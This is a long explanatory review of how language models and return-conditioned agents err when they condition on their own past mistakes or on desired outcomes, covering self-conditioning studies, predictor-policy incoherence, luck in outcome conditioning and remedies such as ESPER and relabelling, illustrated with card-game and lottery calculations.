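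Language models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, a tendency called self-conditioning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs almost no thought. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

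Long texts make language models less accurate even when they contain no mistakes. To separate that effect from the effect of mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

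When the history contained no errors, very large models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. This would make sense if larger models are better at continuing a text the way it began.

Models trained with rewards to reason before answering kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may favour success over a likely continuation, and that it helps that the model no longer sees its reasoning from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, partly because the checks contained errors too.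 Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but this task suits that method because only the last total matters.

The researchers also looked through annotated failures of language-model agents on three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledge that this is subjective.

### A weak author, or plain copying?

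The theory suggests that self-conditioning arises because models learn from human writing, where a page full of mistakes usually has a careless or poorly informed author and more mistakes are likely to follow. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors. But a model may also repeat what is already in the text without inferring anything about who wrote it.

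The kind of mistake should help to distinguish a model that is imitating a weak author, which would make varied errors, from one that is copying its earlier answers, which would repeat particular errors. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave seven fairly small models difficult science questions with four possible answers. They presented a randomly chosen wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply, repeated it up to ten times, and asked the question again. After ten repeats, between 75% and 99% of each model's wrong answers were the planted one. A model imitating a weak author would presumably have chosen the other two wrong answers more often.

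The source of the mistake also made little difference. In a spatial reasoning test with three leading commercial models, accuracy fell by 37% on average when the error appeared as the model's own earlier answer and by 39% when the user suggested it. If the models were inferring something about the author of the answers, the user's mistake should have affected them less, though an assistant may also defer politely to a user. Models also copied replies that weren't mistakes. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only 8 after it had seen one of its replies five times.

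Copying can be looser than this. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models a wrong draft solution, usually written by another model, and told them to check it before solving the problem. One task was to combine four numbers into 24 by arithmetic. Solutions to this puzzle have a definite structure, so the researchers could count how many changes turn one into another. Solutions written after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it than solutions written without it, even when the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong. The models may still have inferred that the draft's author was weak, and being told it was wrong might even have encouraged that inference, but the shared structure suggests copying.

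These results also limit the claim that reasoning prevents self-conditioning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, from 52% to 18%, but reduced GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models could ignore their earlier answers, while these models were told to examine the draft, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

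Sometimes a model continues correctly from a wrong starting point. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a language model with 8 billion parameters process a long list of records and number each reply. Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model counted on from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Serval points out that the model might continue from the wrong number because it relies on the last number, applies a rule of adding one, or continues a pattern. None of these explanations requires the model to treat the error as evidence of a careless author, and the model did keep adding one correctly.

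Errors in a model's context don't always spread. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in a model's written reasoning on questions it had previously answered correctly, then made it continue from there. The model gave a wrong final answer in 28% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%. A simpler classification put the wrong answers at 43%, so the exact shares are uncertain. Late mistakes can also have causes other than earlier errors. In an exploratory analysis, Serval found that the model became worse at recognising repeated records after step 200 even when its history contained no errors, although this rests on five late errors on each of two computers.

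The models may be inferring that the author is weak, but copying explains most of the 2026 results better. The running-total task is the hardest to explain by copying, because the correct total changes at every turn. A model could still copy a looser pattern, such as giving totals that don't follow from the words. Most of the tested models were also post-trained, so Bayes' rule is a less reliable guide to their behaviour. An experiment could better separate the two explanations by planting errors in one kind of task, measuring accuracy in an unrelated one, and varying whether the same named author appears to have written both.

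How a model practises on mistakes seems to matter. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into written reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. The models did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks. When they caught an error of their own, they often repeated it, and the artificial errors differed from the ones they really made. Nam and colleagues had more success by planting mistakes and rewarding models for reaching correct answers anyway. Compared with ordinary reward training, this raised accuracy by 43% when the model's earlier mistakes were in view and by 60% when the user had made the mistake. But the gains didn't reliably carry over to correcting real mistakes over several attempts. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after rejecting a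 draft. This raised its score on those mathematics problems from 18% to 41% when it was given a wrong draft, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

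## Why does a model conditioned on winning avoid plans that need later good moves?

A model conditioned on winning can choose a bad first move, even though there are no earlier moves to misinterpret. Its forecast of winning after that move depends on how the recorded players continued, but the simulated agent will continue differently.

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. A player who chooses three diamonds scores 1. If the first choice is a heart, the player scores 1 with probability one half, whatever they choose afterwards. If the first choice is a diamond and either later choice is a heart, the player scores 0. The best strategy is therefore to choose three diamonds.

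Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. One player in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half of the players open with a heart and half of those win, which adds another quarter. So 3/8 of all players win, and

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

Two out of three winners in the data opened with a heart, and a perfect model will reproduce that proportion.

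| First card | Share of players | Their win rate | Share of winners | Win rate if the simulated agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 50% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| Heart | 50% | 50% | 67% | 50% |

The last column differs from the third because everybody who opened with a diamond and won also played diamonds in the second and third rounds. After a first diamond, the model conditioned on winning gives each further diamond a probability of 1, so the simulated agent never wastes the good opening. But it chooses that opening in only a third of its games. The paper stops at the opening probabilities, and the agent's average score follows from them:

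1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Conditioning on a win does much better than random play, which scores 3/8, but falls well short of the best strategy, which scores 1. Lowering the temperature to near zero makes the agent worse, because it then opens with a heart every time and scores 1/2. Low temperatures helped the chess models by removing scattered errors, but in this game they prevent the agent from choosing the good opening.

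### Whose later moves does the forecast assume?

As with the knight sacrifice, the forecast depends on how often players won after each action. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that these win rates belong to the behaviour policy. After a diamond the rate is 1/4, because a random player still has to get two more cards right, whereas the simulated agent's win rate is 1. Using 1/4 makes the diamond look half as good as the heart, but it would look twice as good if the forecast used the simulated agent's rate.

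Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It is related to the trader's delusion, except that the action is misleading evidence about the player's later moves rather than about a hidden fact such as the share price. An opening diamond is evidence that a random player will choose the next two cards, because most people who open with a diamond are random players who go on to lose.

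The same thing could happen in chess. Suppose that club players who sacrifice a rook for an attack win only 30% of the time, because few of them find the right continuation, while those who make a quiet move win half their games. A model conditioned on winning will tend to avoid the sacrifice. But if it did sacrifice the rook, its next moves would resemble those of the few players who knew how to continue.

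Douglas and colleagues describe such agents as overly conservative. In the card game this is caution of an odd kind, since the heart is a coin toss and the diamond is a certain win for anybody who follows it up. The agent avoids relying on its own later skill. (Conditioning can also make an agent too bold, when the wins in the data owed something to luck.)

### Longer games and a few experts

The problem grows quickly with the number of moves a plan needs. If the game has n rounds and only n diamonds in a row earn the certain prize, a random player wins that way with probability 1/2ⁿ, while the heart still supplies a quarter of all players with a win. So

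P(diamond first | win) = (1/2ⁿ) / (1/2ⁿ + 1/4) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ⁻²)

With ten rounds this is 1/257. The simulated agent would still play perfectly after a first diamond, but it would open with one in about 0.4% of games and score 0.502 on average, barely better than always choosing a heart.

Real data usually include some good players. Suppose a share e of the players are experts who always play diamonds, and the rest choose at random. In the three-round game, the winners who opened with a diamond make up e + (1 − e)/8 of all players, and those who opened with a heart make up (1 − e)/4. The diamond is the likelier opening among winners when

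e + (1 − e)/8 > (1 − e)/4

which simplifies to e > 1/9. With ten rounds the threshold is just under 1/5, and however long the game gets it never exceeds 1/5.

| Share of experts | Diamond first among winners, 3 rounds | Diamond first among winners, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 35% | 4% |
| 10% | 49% | 31% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 82% | 80% |

A small share of experts makes more difference in the long game, because random players hardly ever win with diamonds there. When 1% of players are experts, they account for about 90% of the ten-round winners who opened with a diamond. But lucky wins with hearts still outnumber theirs.

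In this game, conditioning on a win can be worse than not conditioning at all. With 5% experts, 52.5% of all players open with a diamond, because the random players split evenly and the experts all choose the diamond. Diamonds are also the most common choice in the later rounds, so a program that always plays the most common card, without conditioning, plays three diamonds and wins every game. Conditioned on a win, the same model gives the diamond a probability of 42%, so the program opens with a heart and wins half its games. If the weak players favoured hearts instead of choosing evenly, playing the most common card could fail too.

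### Does the definition measure the failure?

Douglas and colleagues define the incoherence κ of a policy π as

κ(π) = Σ D_KL( P(a | s, win) ‖ P(a | s) )

where the sum runs over all situations s, and D_KL is the KL divergence used earlier to measure the delusion. In words, one takes each situation, compares the probabilities of the actions with and without the information that the player goes on to win, and adds up the differences. The total is zero when learning that the player wins would change none of the forecasts.

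A calculation for the three-round game shows a difficulty with this definition. For the random players, the opening contributes

1/3 × ln(2/3) + 2/3 × ln(4/3) = 0.057

The second and third rounds after a diamond each contribute ln 2, or 0.693. The contribution after a heart is zero. The sum must exclude positions from which nobody can win, since conditioning on a win has no meaning there. The total is 1.443. The opening, where the agent makes its only mistake, contributes 4% of it, and the other 96% comes from the two positions where conditioning on a win makes the play perfect.

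The measure can also miss the mistake altogether. If a first heart won a quarter of the time instead of half, random players would win equally often with either opening. Conditioning would leave each card at 50%, so the opening's contribution would be zero. But the simulated agent would win every game after a diamond and only a quarter after a heart, so choosing by coin toss would be a serious error.

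The incoherence can also be positive when there are no later moves. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, considers a single choice between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If players choose each machine half the time, conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the better one from 50% to 50.5%, so the incoherence is slightly above zero. With machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time, it would be 0.193, more than three times the contribution of the opening in the card game.

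The formula therefore seems to measure how far conditioning moves the policy. Russo proves an exact result about that distance, using the chi-squared divergence, a different measure that is also zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. In each situation, the distance equals the relative gain in success from changing that one choice and leaving the rest of the game to the behaviour policy. At the opening of the card game, both are 1/9. Choosing diamonds a third of the time and then playing at random wins 5/12 of games, a relative gain of 1/9 over the 3/8 won by random play throughout. So the shift towards hearts is an improvement for a player who will play the rest of the game at random.

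Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never makes the success rate lower than it is in the data. On this account, a large distance is almost the opposite of a failure, because it means that conditioning has a lot to improve.

Elsewhere, Douglas and colleagues describe incoherence in a way that fits the card game better, as the difference between how the model predicts an average agent will do and how its own conditioned agent does. One could measure this for each action by comparing the win rate when the recorded players continue with the win rate when the simulated agent does. These are 25% and 100% for the diamond, and both are 50% for the heart. The agent loses a third of a point because it chooses its opening according to the recorded players' win rates instead of its own.

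In the paper's tic-tac-toe experiment, further training on the model's own games raised its score but hardly changed its measured incoherence. The paper's theory doesn't rule this out, since it only says that measured incoherence approaches zero if retraining continues forever.

### Why a larger model gives the same answer

More data of the same kind would only make the forecast of 1/3 more precise. In 80 games by random players, we expect 10 winners who opened with a diamond and 20 who opened with a heart. In 80 million games, both numbers are a million times larger, so the ratio is the same. A larger network may match that ratio more closely, but this doesn't help because the ratio itself causes the problem.

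Eysenbach and colleagues make the same point about a related failure. Their data come from an agent pursuing several goals, and the training labels each action with the outcome it led to, which discards the information about which goal the agent was pursuing. In their example with two goals, the resulting policies earned about 13% less than the policies that produced the data. They argue that neither more powerful networks nor larger datasets can fix this, because the cause lies in the distributions being learned.

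A different kind of data can help, and so can a better description of the player. If the records identify the experts, the model can predict that an expert will always play a diamond first, even if only 1% of players are experts. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect the problem to persist in large models on tasks where nothing in the input can identify a competent agent.

As in the castling example, earlier play can reveal skill. Suppose again that 1% of players are experts, and that the model is given a player's earlier games before it predicts the next one. A random player plays three diamonds in one game out of eight. After one such game, the probability that the player is an expert rises from 1% to 7.5%, which is still below the threshold of 1/9. After two, it is 39%, and the model conditioned on a win now gives the diamond a probability of 76%. Writing two perfect games into the model's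 input could produce the same effect. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence might help explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well, and this is one way it could do so.

### The failure needs chance

In some games the agent's wrong assumption about its own future doesn't make its play worse. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares planning with several ways of conditioning on a good result. It shows that conditioning leads to optimal choices if actions have fully predictable effects and the result is all or nothing. This is because an action can have a positive probability given a win only if a win is still possible after it. If the agent keeps choosing such actions and nothing is left to chance, it must end up winning.

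Suppose we change the card game so that a first heart wins if the second card is also a heart and loses otherwise, with no coin toss. Random players still win half the time after a heart and a quarter of the time after a diamond, so the simulated agent still opens with a diamond in only a third of its games. But after a heart it now always plays a second heart, so it wins every game. It still chooses its opening based on random players' win rates instead of its own, but it can now win from either opening. In the original game, later skill can't change the result of the coin toss.

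Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also used 5,000 small artificial problems to test how much chance matters. Each problem had four time steps and a single all-or-nothing reward at the end. The methods that average over random later actions made good choices when chance played a small part. When it played a large part, the researchers' own approximate planning method did better than all the other kinds of inference.

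When a language model writes text, the word it chooses is the word that appears, so, as Russo notes, the process has no randomness beyond the model's own choices. If a fixed procedure then marks a proof right or wrong, a perfect predictor conditioned on "right" would in principle always write a correct proof, whatever its training data implied about how weak mathematicians would write the later steps. (Real models are far from perfect predictors of such rare events.) Incoherence should matter more when a model uses tools that may fail, negotiates with people or plays against an opponent, because the results then depend on things it doesn't choose.

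### What planning does differently

A planner values an action by the best play that can follow it, whereas conditioning uses the average play that did follow it. In the card game, the planner works backwards. After two diamonds, the best third card wins for certain, so that position is worth 1. Opening with a diamond is also worth 1, because the planner can then play a second diamond. Opening with a heart is worth 1/2, so the planner opens with a diamond.

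A search that looks only part of the way ahead has to estimate the value of the positions where it stops. If that estimate comes from the recorded players, the search again assumes that later play will resemble theirs. In the three-round game, a program that looks one card ahead and then assumes random play values the diamond at 1/4 and the heart at 1/2. If it looks two cards ahead, it values both at 1/2. It values the diamond above the heart only when it looks at all three cards, and in a ten-round game it would have to look at all ten.

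The program could do better by letting the simulated agent play out the rest of the game after each first card. It would then find a 100% win rate after a diamond and 50% after a heart, and would need to compare only those two cards. Allie's chess search is somewhere in between, because its scores for positions come from human games. Douglas and colleagues say the tree search used in strong game-playing programs can be seen as addressing incoherence, because training on the search results shifts the policy towards moves that work when good moves follow them.

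The same forecasts can also give a different answer if one asks for a whole game at once. Among the winning games of random players, the sequence of three diamonds makes up a third, and each of the four sequences that start with a heart makes up a sixth. Three diamonds is therefore the most probable winning game, even though a heart is the most probable first card. However, choosing the most probable successful course of events isn't reliable, because it ignores how likely events are to go differently and end in failure. In another game designed by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, an agent that did this perfectly earned only about 0.13 out of a possible 1.

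That game also shows that a planner can be too cautious if it is wrong about its own future behaviour. The agent has to end at one particular location out of six. With a control knob at its highest setting, it can jump to any location, but the right jump depends on where it is at the time, which it can't know in advance. Turning the knob down makes any jump more likely to land on the goal, but cuts the prize from 1 to 0.33. A planner that takes into account that it can check its location before jumping leaves the knob at its highest setting, waits until the last step and earns 1. The other planner tested replans at every step, but each time it evaluates its options as though it had to commit to a fixed sequence of actions. It spends its first five moves turning the knob down and earns 0.33.

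The second planner makes a similar mistake, even though this example involves no data from weak players. It gives up two thirds of the prize to avoid depending on a skill it has.

### What would count as seeing it in a language model?

Douglas and colleagues left testing full-scale language models to future work. Nobody seems to have published a direct test since, so the evidence for predictor-policy incoherence consists of mathematics and experiments with small games.

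A convincing test would have the model choose between a plan with several demanding steps and an alternative whose result depends on chance rather than later skill. Researchers would first make the model start the plan and measure how often it succeeds. The test would show incoherence if the model, when free to choose, avoided a plan it usually completes, and its forecasts of success matched the record of the people in its data better than its own. General risk aversion could produce the same choices, so the test would also need single-step gambles with the same chance of success as the plan. A model that is only risk-averse would avoid those too.

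The cleanest test would probably be to fine-tune a base model on written records of weak players in an unfamiliar game. Researchers would then know exactly how often those players succeeded after each opening, and could vary the length of the plan or the share of experts to check whether the model's choices follow the predicted curve.

Existing studies of how well models judge their own abilities come fairly close to such a design, and mostly find overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of contracts that each paid a dollar if they solved the task and cost a dollar if they failed. Their decisions were roughly rational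 given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. On tasks with many steps, all the Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident as they went along.

Other studies also find that models overestimate their abilities. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models could solve a mathematics question themselves or delegate it, and they took on more questions than they could solve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an even larger error. After finishing their tasks, agents based on Gemini estimated their success rate at 77%, when it was 22%.

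This is the opposite of the caution in the card game, but it doesn't refute the theory. The agent in that game is too cautious because the people in its data play worse than it does. If a model judged its chances by the record of people who are better at a task than it is, the same mistake would make it overconfident. For example, programmers who publish a solution have usually got it to work. The overconfidence could also have other causes, such as post-training that rewards confident answers. To tell these explanations apart, the studies would have to compare the models' estimates with human success rates on the same tasks.

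Time estimates give a more suggestive hint that models describe human authors instead of themselves. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated how long they would need for a task by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes, as a person might, for work that took them seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks from 18 benchmarks and found that they still mostly overestimated their own running time. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their work will take.

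A model that applied human durations to its own work would make errors like these. But a wrong time estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice of plan. Researchers could test whether it does by giving an agent a deadline and checking whether it turns down a long task it could easily finish in time.

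## What happens when good outcomes were partly luck?

Outcome conditioning can also make an agent take too much risk. Suppose a game offers a choice between 1 point for certain and a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of 10 points, and the recorded players choose each half the time. The ticket is worth 0.1 points on average, a tenth as much as the certain point. But every player who scored 10 chose the ticket, so a model conditioned on a score of 10 chooses it every time.

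| Requested score | Chance of buying the ticket | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 50% | 0.55 |
| Exactly 10 | 100% | 0.1 |
| At least 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Exactly 1 | 0% | 1 |

The request for at least 1 point works well because most of the players who meet it took the certain point:

P(certain point | at least 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

The forecast for a score of 10 is just as accurate, but it describes only the winners. For each winner, 99 other players bought a ticket and got nothing. The simulated agent can copy the winners' decision to buy a ticket but not their luck.

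Conditioning lowers the average score here. This is compatible with Russo's proof that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, because the proof doesn't cover the average score. If success means scoring 10, conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5% to 1%.

### Learning from what the agent controls

Several groups analysed this problem in 2022, soon after the Decision Transformer appeared. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used a game with three equally common choices. One always gives 1 point. Another gives 1 point half the time, but its losses are so heavy that it averages −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble. Of the players who scored exactly 1, two thirds took the certain point and one third gambled, so an agent conditioned on that score averages

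2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

Even asking for a modest score therefore leads to worse play if a bad gamble sometimes produces the same score. Paster and colleagues also point out that the usual tests of return conditioning, such as simulated robots and Atari games, involve little or no chance and so hide the problem.

They prove that such an agent can reach a goal every time only if knowing that a past player reached it gives us no extra information about how the environment responded to that player's actions. A score of 10 in the lottery doesn't meet this condition, because learning that a player scored 10 raises the probability that their ticket won from 1% to 100%. A score of exactly 1 does, since anyone who takes the certain point gets it.

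Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each game's score with the average score of games played in the same way. In the lottery, every ticket buyer would get the label 0.1, including the winners, so a request for 1 point would select the option that guarantees it. In larger games, a network sorts the games into groups that help to predict the player's actions, while a second network is trained to predict from the groups what the environment will do next. Training penalises any grouping that helps the second network, because it contains information about luck. ESPER then labels each group with its average score and trains an ordinary return-conditioned agent on the labels.

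Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The best return-conditioned agent reached the target tile 57% of the time, compared with 81% for ESPER. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps didn't improve the return-conditioned agent. They also tested Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes failed to defend the right-hand column, with data that included players who always dropped their pieces there. ESPER averaged 0.99 out of 1. The paper gives the return-conditioned agent's best result as 0.8 in a table but 0.2 in the text, so the size of ESPER's advantage is unclear.

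ESPER depends on a reasonably good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings. Because it averages outcomes, it also can't distinguish a safe strategy from a risky one with the same mean, which matters if a single bad result would be a disaster.

### Separating the driver from the road

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines optimism bias as an agent's tendency to act as though the environment will cooperate. In the paper's introductory example, one action gives 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another gives 6 or 4. The second action is better on average and in the worst case, but an agent conditioned on 10 always chooses the first.

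They then tested the Decision Transformer in a driving simulation. One car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car brakes at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds away. There is no advance sign of which it will do. The score is the distance travelled, minus 100 for a crash. The training data came from automatic drivers with different levels of aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

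| Method | Average score | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with no target | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest score in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average score of the best driver | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Separate models of driver and traffic | 78.5 | 100% |

With the highest target, the agent crashed every time the leading car braked. With the best driver's average as its target, it never crashed but drove too cautiously when the road was clear. That average mixes trips with and without braking, so it's probably too low a target for a clear road. The same network produced both behaviors, and the best target was hard to guess in advance.

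In the last row, one network models how drivers act and another models how traffic responds. The planner combines up to 16 driving styles with up to 16 traffic responses and predicts a score for each of the 256 pairs. It picks the style whose lowest predicted score is highest, carries out its first action and then plans again. In the lottery, this method would take the certain point, because the worst result of buying a ticket is 0. But it would also turn down a ticket with a 99% chance of 10 points if its model of events included the losing case. The method can therefore make a planner too cautious instead of too bold, though that may be an improvement in traffic.

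The evidence from more realistic driving is mixed. In an unfamiliar simulated town, the Decision Transformer with the highest target completed 92% of routes and plain imitation completed 95%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On a harder set of routes, the high-target Decision Transformer had 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for imitation. Villaflor and colleagues' method scored 68.5 on those routes, slightly below the 70.4 scored by a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target. Optimism bias caused the crashes in the simple test, but it seems to have mattered less than other weaknesses in the harder one.

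### When does asking for a score work?

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which an agent achieves roughly the score it is asked for:

- The world must be nearly deterministic, so that each action has its usual effect except with a small probability ε.
- The data must cover the request, with at least a share α of games from each starting position reaching that score.
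- The target must be consistent, which means that it falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as in the Decision Transformer.

For a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

requested score − average score achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the agent achieves at least the requested score on average. It then plays optimally if the requested score is the best achievable and the data cover it.

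The term 1/α shows why a small amount of chance can do great harm. We can rescale the lottery so that the jackpot is worth 1 and the certain point 0.1. The ticket usually does nothing, and it departs from this usual effect 1% of the time, so ε is 0.01. Only 0.5% of games reach the jackpot, so 1/α is 200 and the bound is 0.01 × (200 + 2) = 2.02. The gap can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The actual gap is 0.99. It is so large because the requested score occurs only when the ticket departs from its usual effect.

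Requesting a lower score solves the problem in the lottery, but not in every game. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the only possible scores are 0 and 1. Suppose a good action wins 99% of the time but only 1% of players choose it, while a bad action wins 1% of the time and 99% choose it. Wins with each action then make up 0.99% of all games, so an agent conditioned on winning chooses each action half the time. It wins half its games, far more than the players' 2% but far fewer than the 99% it could win by always choosing the good action. Requesting a score of 0, the only other option, would give worse results.

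Coverage can be a problem even without chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a predictable game with two routes. The better route can earn 1 point at each step, but the recorded players make the right move there only a tenth of the time. The worse route can earn half a point at each step, and players make the right move there half the time. Because few players succeed on the better route, requesting any positive score that the worse route can reach makes the worse route the more likely choice. Only a request above H/2, where H is the number of steps, favours the better route. In a 20-step game, that means more than 10 points, which at most one recorded game in 20 billion would reach.

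### Combining parts of different games

The data may also contain good play even if no single game contains all of it. Suppose that in some recordings the player starts at the entrance to a maze and never scores. In half of these, the player reaches a junction but always turns the wrong way. In other recordings, the player starts elsewhere, reaches the same junction, turns the right way and scores 1. Someone who reads all the recordings can see how to get from the entrance to the prize.

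A return-conditioned agent can't do this, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with a small example of this kind. No recording that starts at the entrance scores 1, so the data contain no example of what a player who did so would do. If asked for 0 instead, the agent goes to the junction half the time and then turns the wrong way, like the players who scored 0.

Dynamic programming solves the problem by working backwards, like the planner in the card game. It gives the junction a value of 1, and therefore gives the same value to the move that leads there from the entrance. Researchers call combining recorded episodes, or trajectories, in this way "stitching". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the need for stitching as a reason pure sequence modelling may be insufficient.

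Giving a model more of the past can make stitching harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a maze where the common route from the start led to positions from which other recordings reached the goal. A simple network given only the current position did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because its input included the route so far, and no recording with that beginning reached the goal. When the researchers added recordings that led away from the goal, the simple network failed too. It had apparently succeeded earlier by following the common route rather than by using the requested outcome.

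In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the single request with a new one at every step. Each request is for the highest remaining score that any recorded player achieved from the current position. In the maze, the request at the entrance is still 0, so the agent goes to the junction only half the time. But the request at the junction is now 1, so the agent turns the correct way there and wins half its games.

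A further step is to relabel the recordings. A player can still score 1 from the junction, so the move from the entrance to the junction gets the label 1 instead of 0. Requesting a 1 at the entrance now selects that move, and the agent wins every time. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic game of H steps, H − 1 rounds of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The relabelling resembles dynamic programming, but each round uses scores from the previous one.

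This remedy is risky because the highest recorded score may be due to luck. For large problems, Liu and colleagues estimate a high percentile of the recorded scores instead of the maximum, and the choice of percentile can change what the agent does. In the lottery, only 0.5% of players score 10, so the 99th percentile is 1 and the agent takes the certain point. If the 99.9th percentile is used instead, the target is 10 and the agent buys the ticket.

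But a low percentile can miss rare skill. In a maze test where 10% of recordings reached the goal, the method worked at the 95th percentile but failed at the 85th. When 1% reached the goal, it failed at the 90th and needed the 99th. The percentile should therefore be high when good results reflect rare skill and lower when they reflect rare luck, but the scores alone don't show which is the case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type can fail badly in games of chance.

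### Requests beyond the data

Nobody in the lottery scores 20. If we request 20 anyway, the probability of buying a ticket is the share of ticket buyers among zero players, which is undefined. A network will still output an action, but the action may not be sensible. A request can also become impossible during a game, because the Decision Transformer lowers its target only when it scores points. After a run of bad luck, the remaining target may be higher than any player has earned in the amount of time left.

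Liu and colleagues' tests show what can happen in practice. They used a simple return-conditioned network on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, where an expert scores 100. On data from a single middling policy, the results fell as the request rose:

| Requested score | Score on middling data | Score on data that include an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 43.1 | 85.5 |
| 90 | 36.8 | 91.0 |
| 110 | 25.5 | 91.1 |

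The high requests did no harm when the data included an expert, even though 110 is above the expert's own average. Liu and colleagues' method, which doesn't need a user to guess the right target, scored a total of 602 across nine robot datasets, compared with 524 for the best of the three fixed requests.

The requested score may also have little effect on what a network does. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that several earlier methods behaved almost identically on HalfCheetah whatever score was requested. They train a second network to estimate each action's average future score, and penalise the agent if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimate. In the lottery, raising the request from 1 to 10 would move the agent from an action worth 1 on average to one worth 0.1, so the penalty would discourage the switch.

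Across nine datasets, this reduced the typical gap between requested and achieved scores from 21.4 points for the Decision Transformer to 9.0. Yang and Zhang also prove that as the requested score grows without limit, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, provided the data cover all actions. An impossibly high request therefore amounts to asking the agent to do as well as possible. How good the chosen action is depends on how accurate the estimates are. The tests used standard robot tasks that involve little chance, so they don't show how well the method handles luck.

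Another approach is to measure what each request produces. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take one target for reward and another for safety cost, such as time spent in a forbidden area. It proves that in a nearly deterministic world, and under some further assumptions, the gap between targets and results is mainly an error that varies smoothly with the targets and shrinks as the data grow. Because the error is smooth, trying one pair of targets gives information about similar pairs.

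Their method starts with targets known to be safe and moves outwards, trying only targets that are very likely to stay within the cost limit. If the statistical model of the results is right, every trial stays within the limit with a chosen high probability. In nine robot tasks with one cost limit, it was the only one of seven methods that stayed within the limit every time. The same type of agent with conventional targets broke the limit in two tasks, once by more than double. Wachi and colleagues note that their guarantee covers finding nearly the best targets, not nearly the best policy.

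### What makes an agent cautious or bold?

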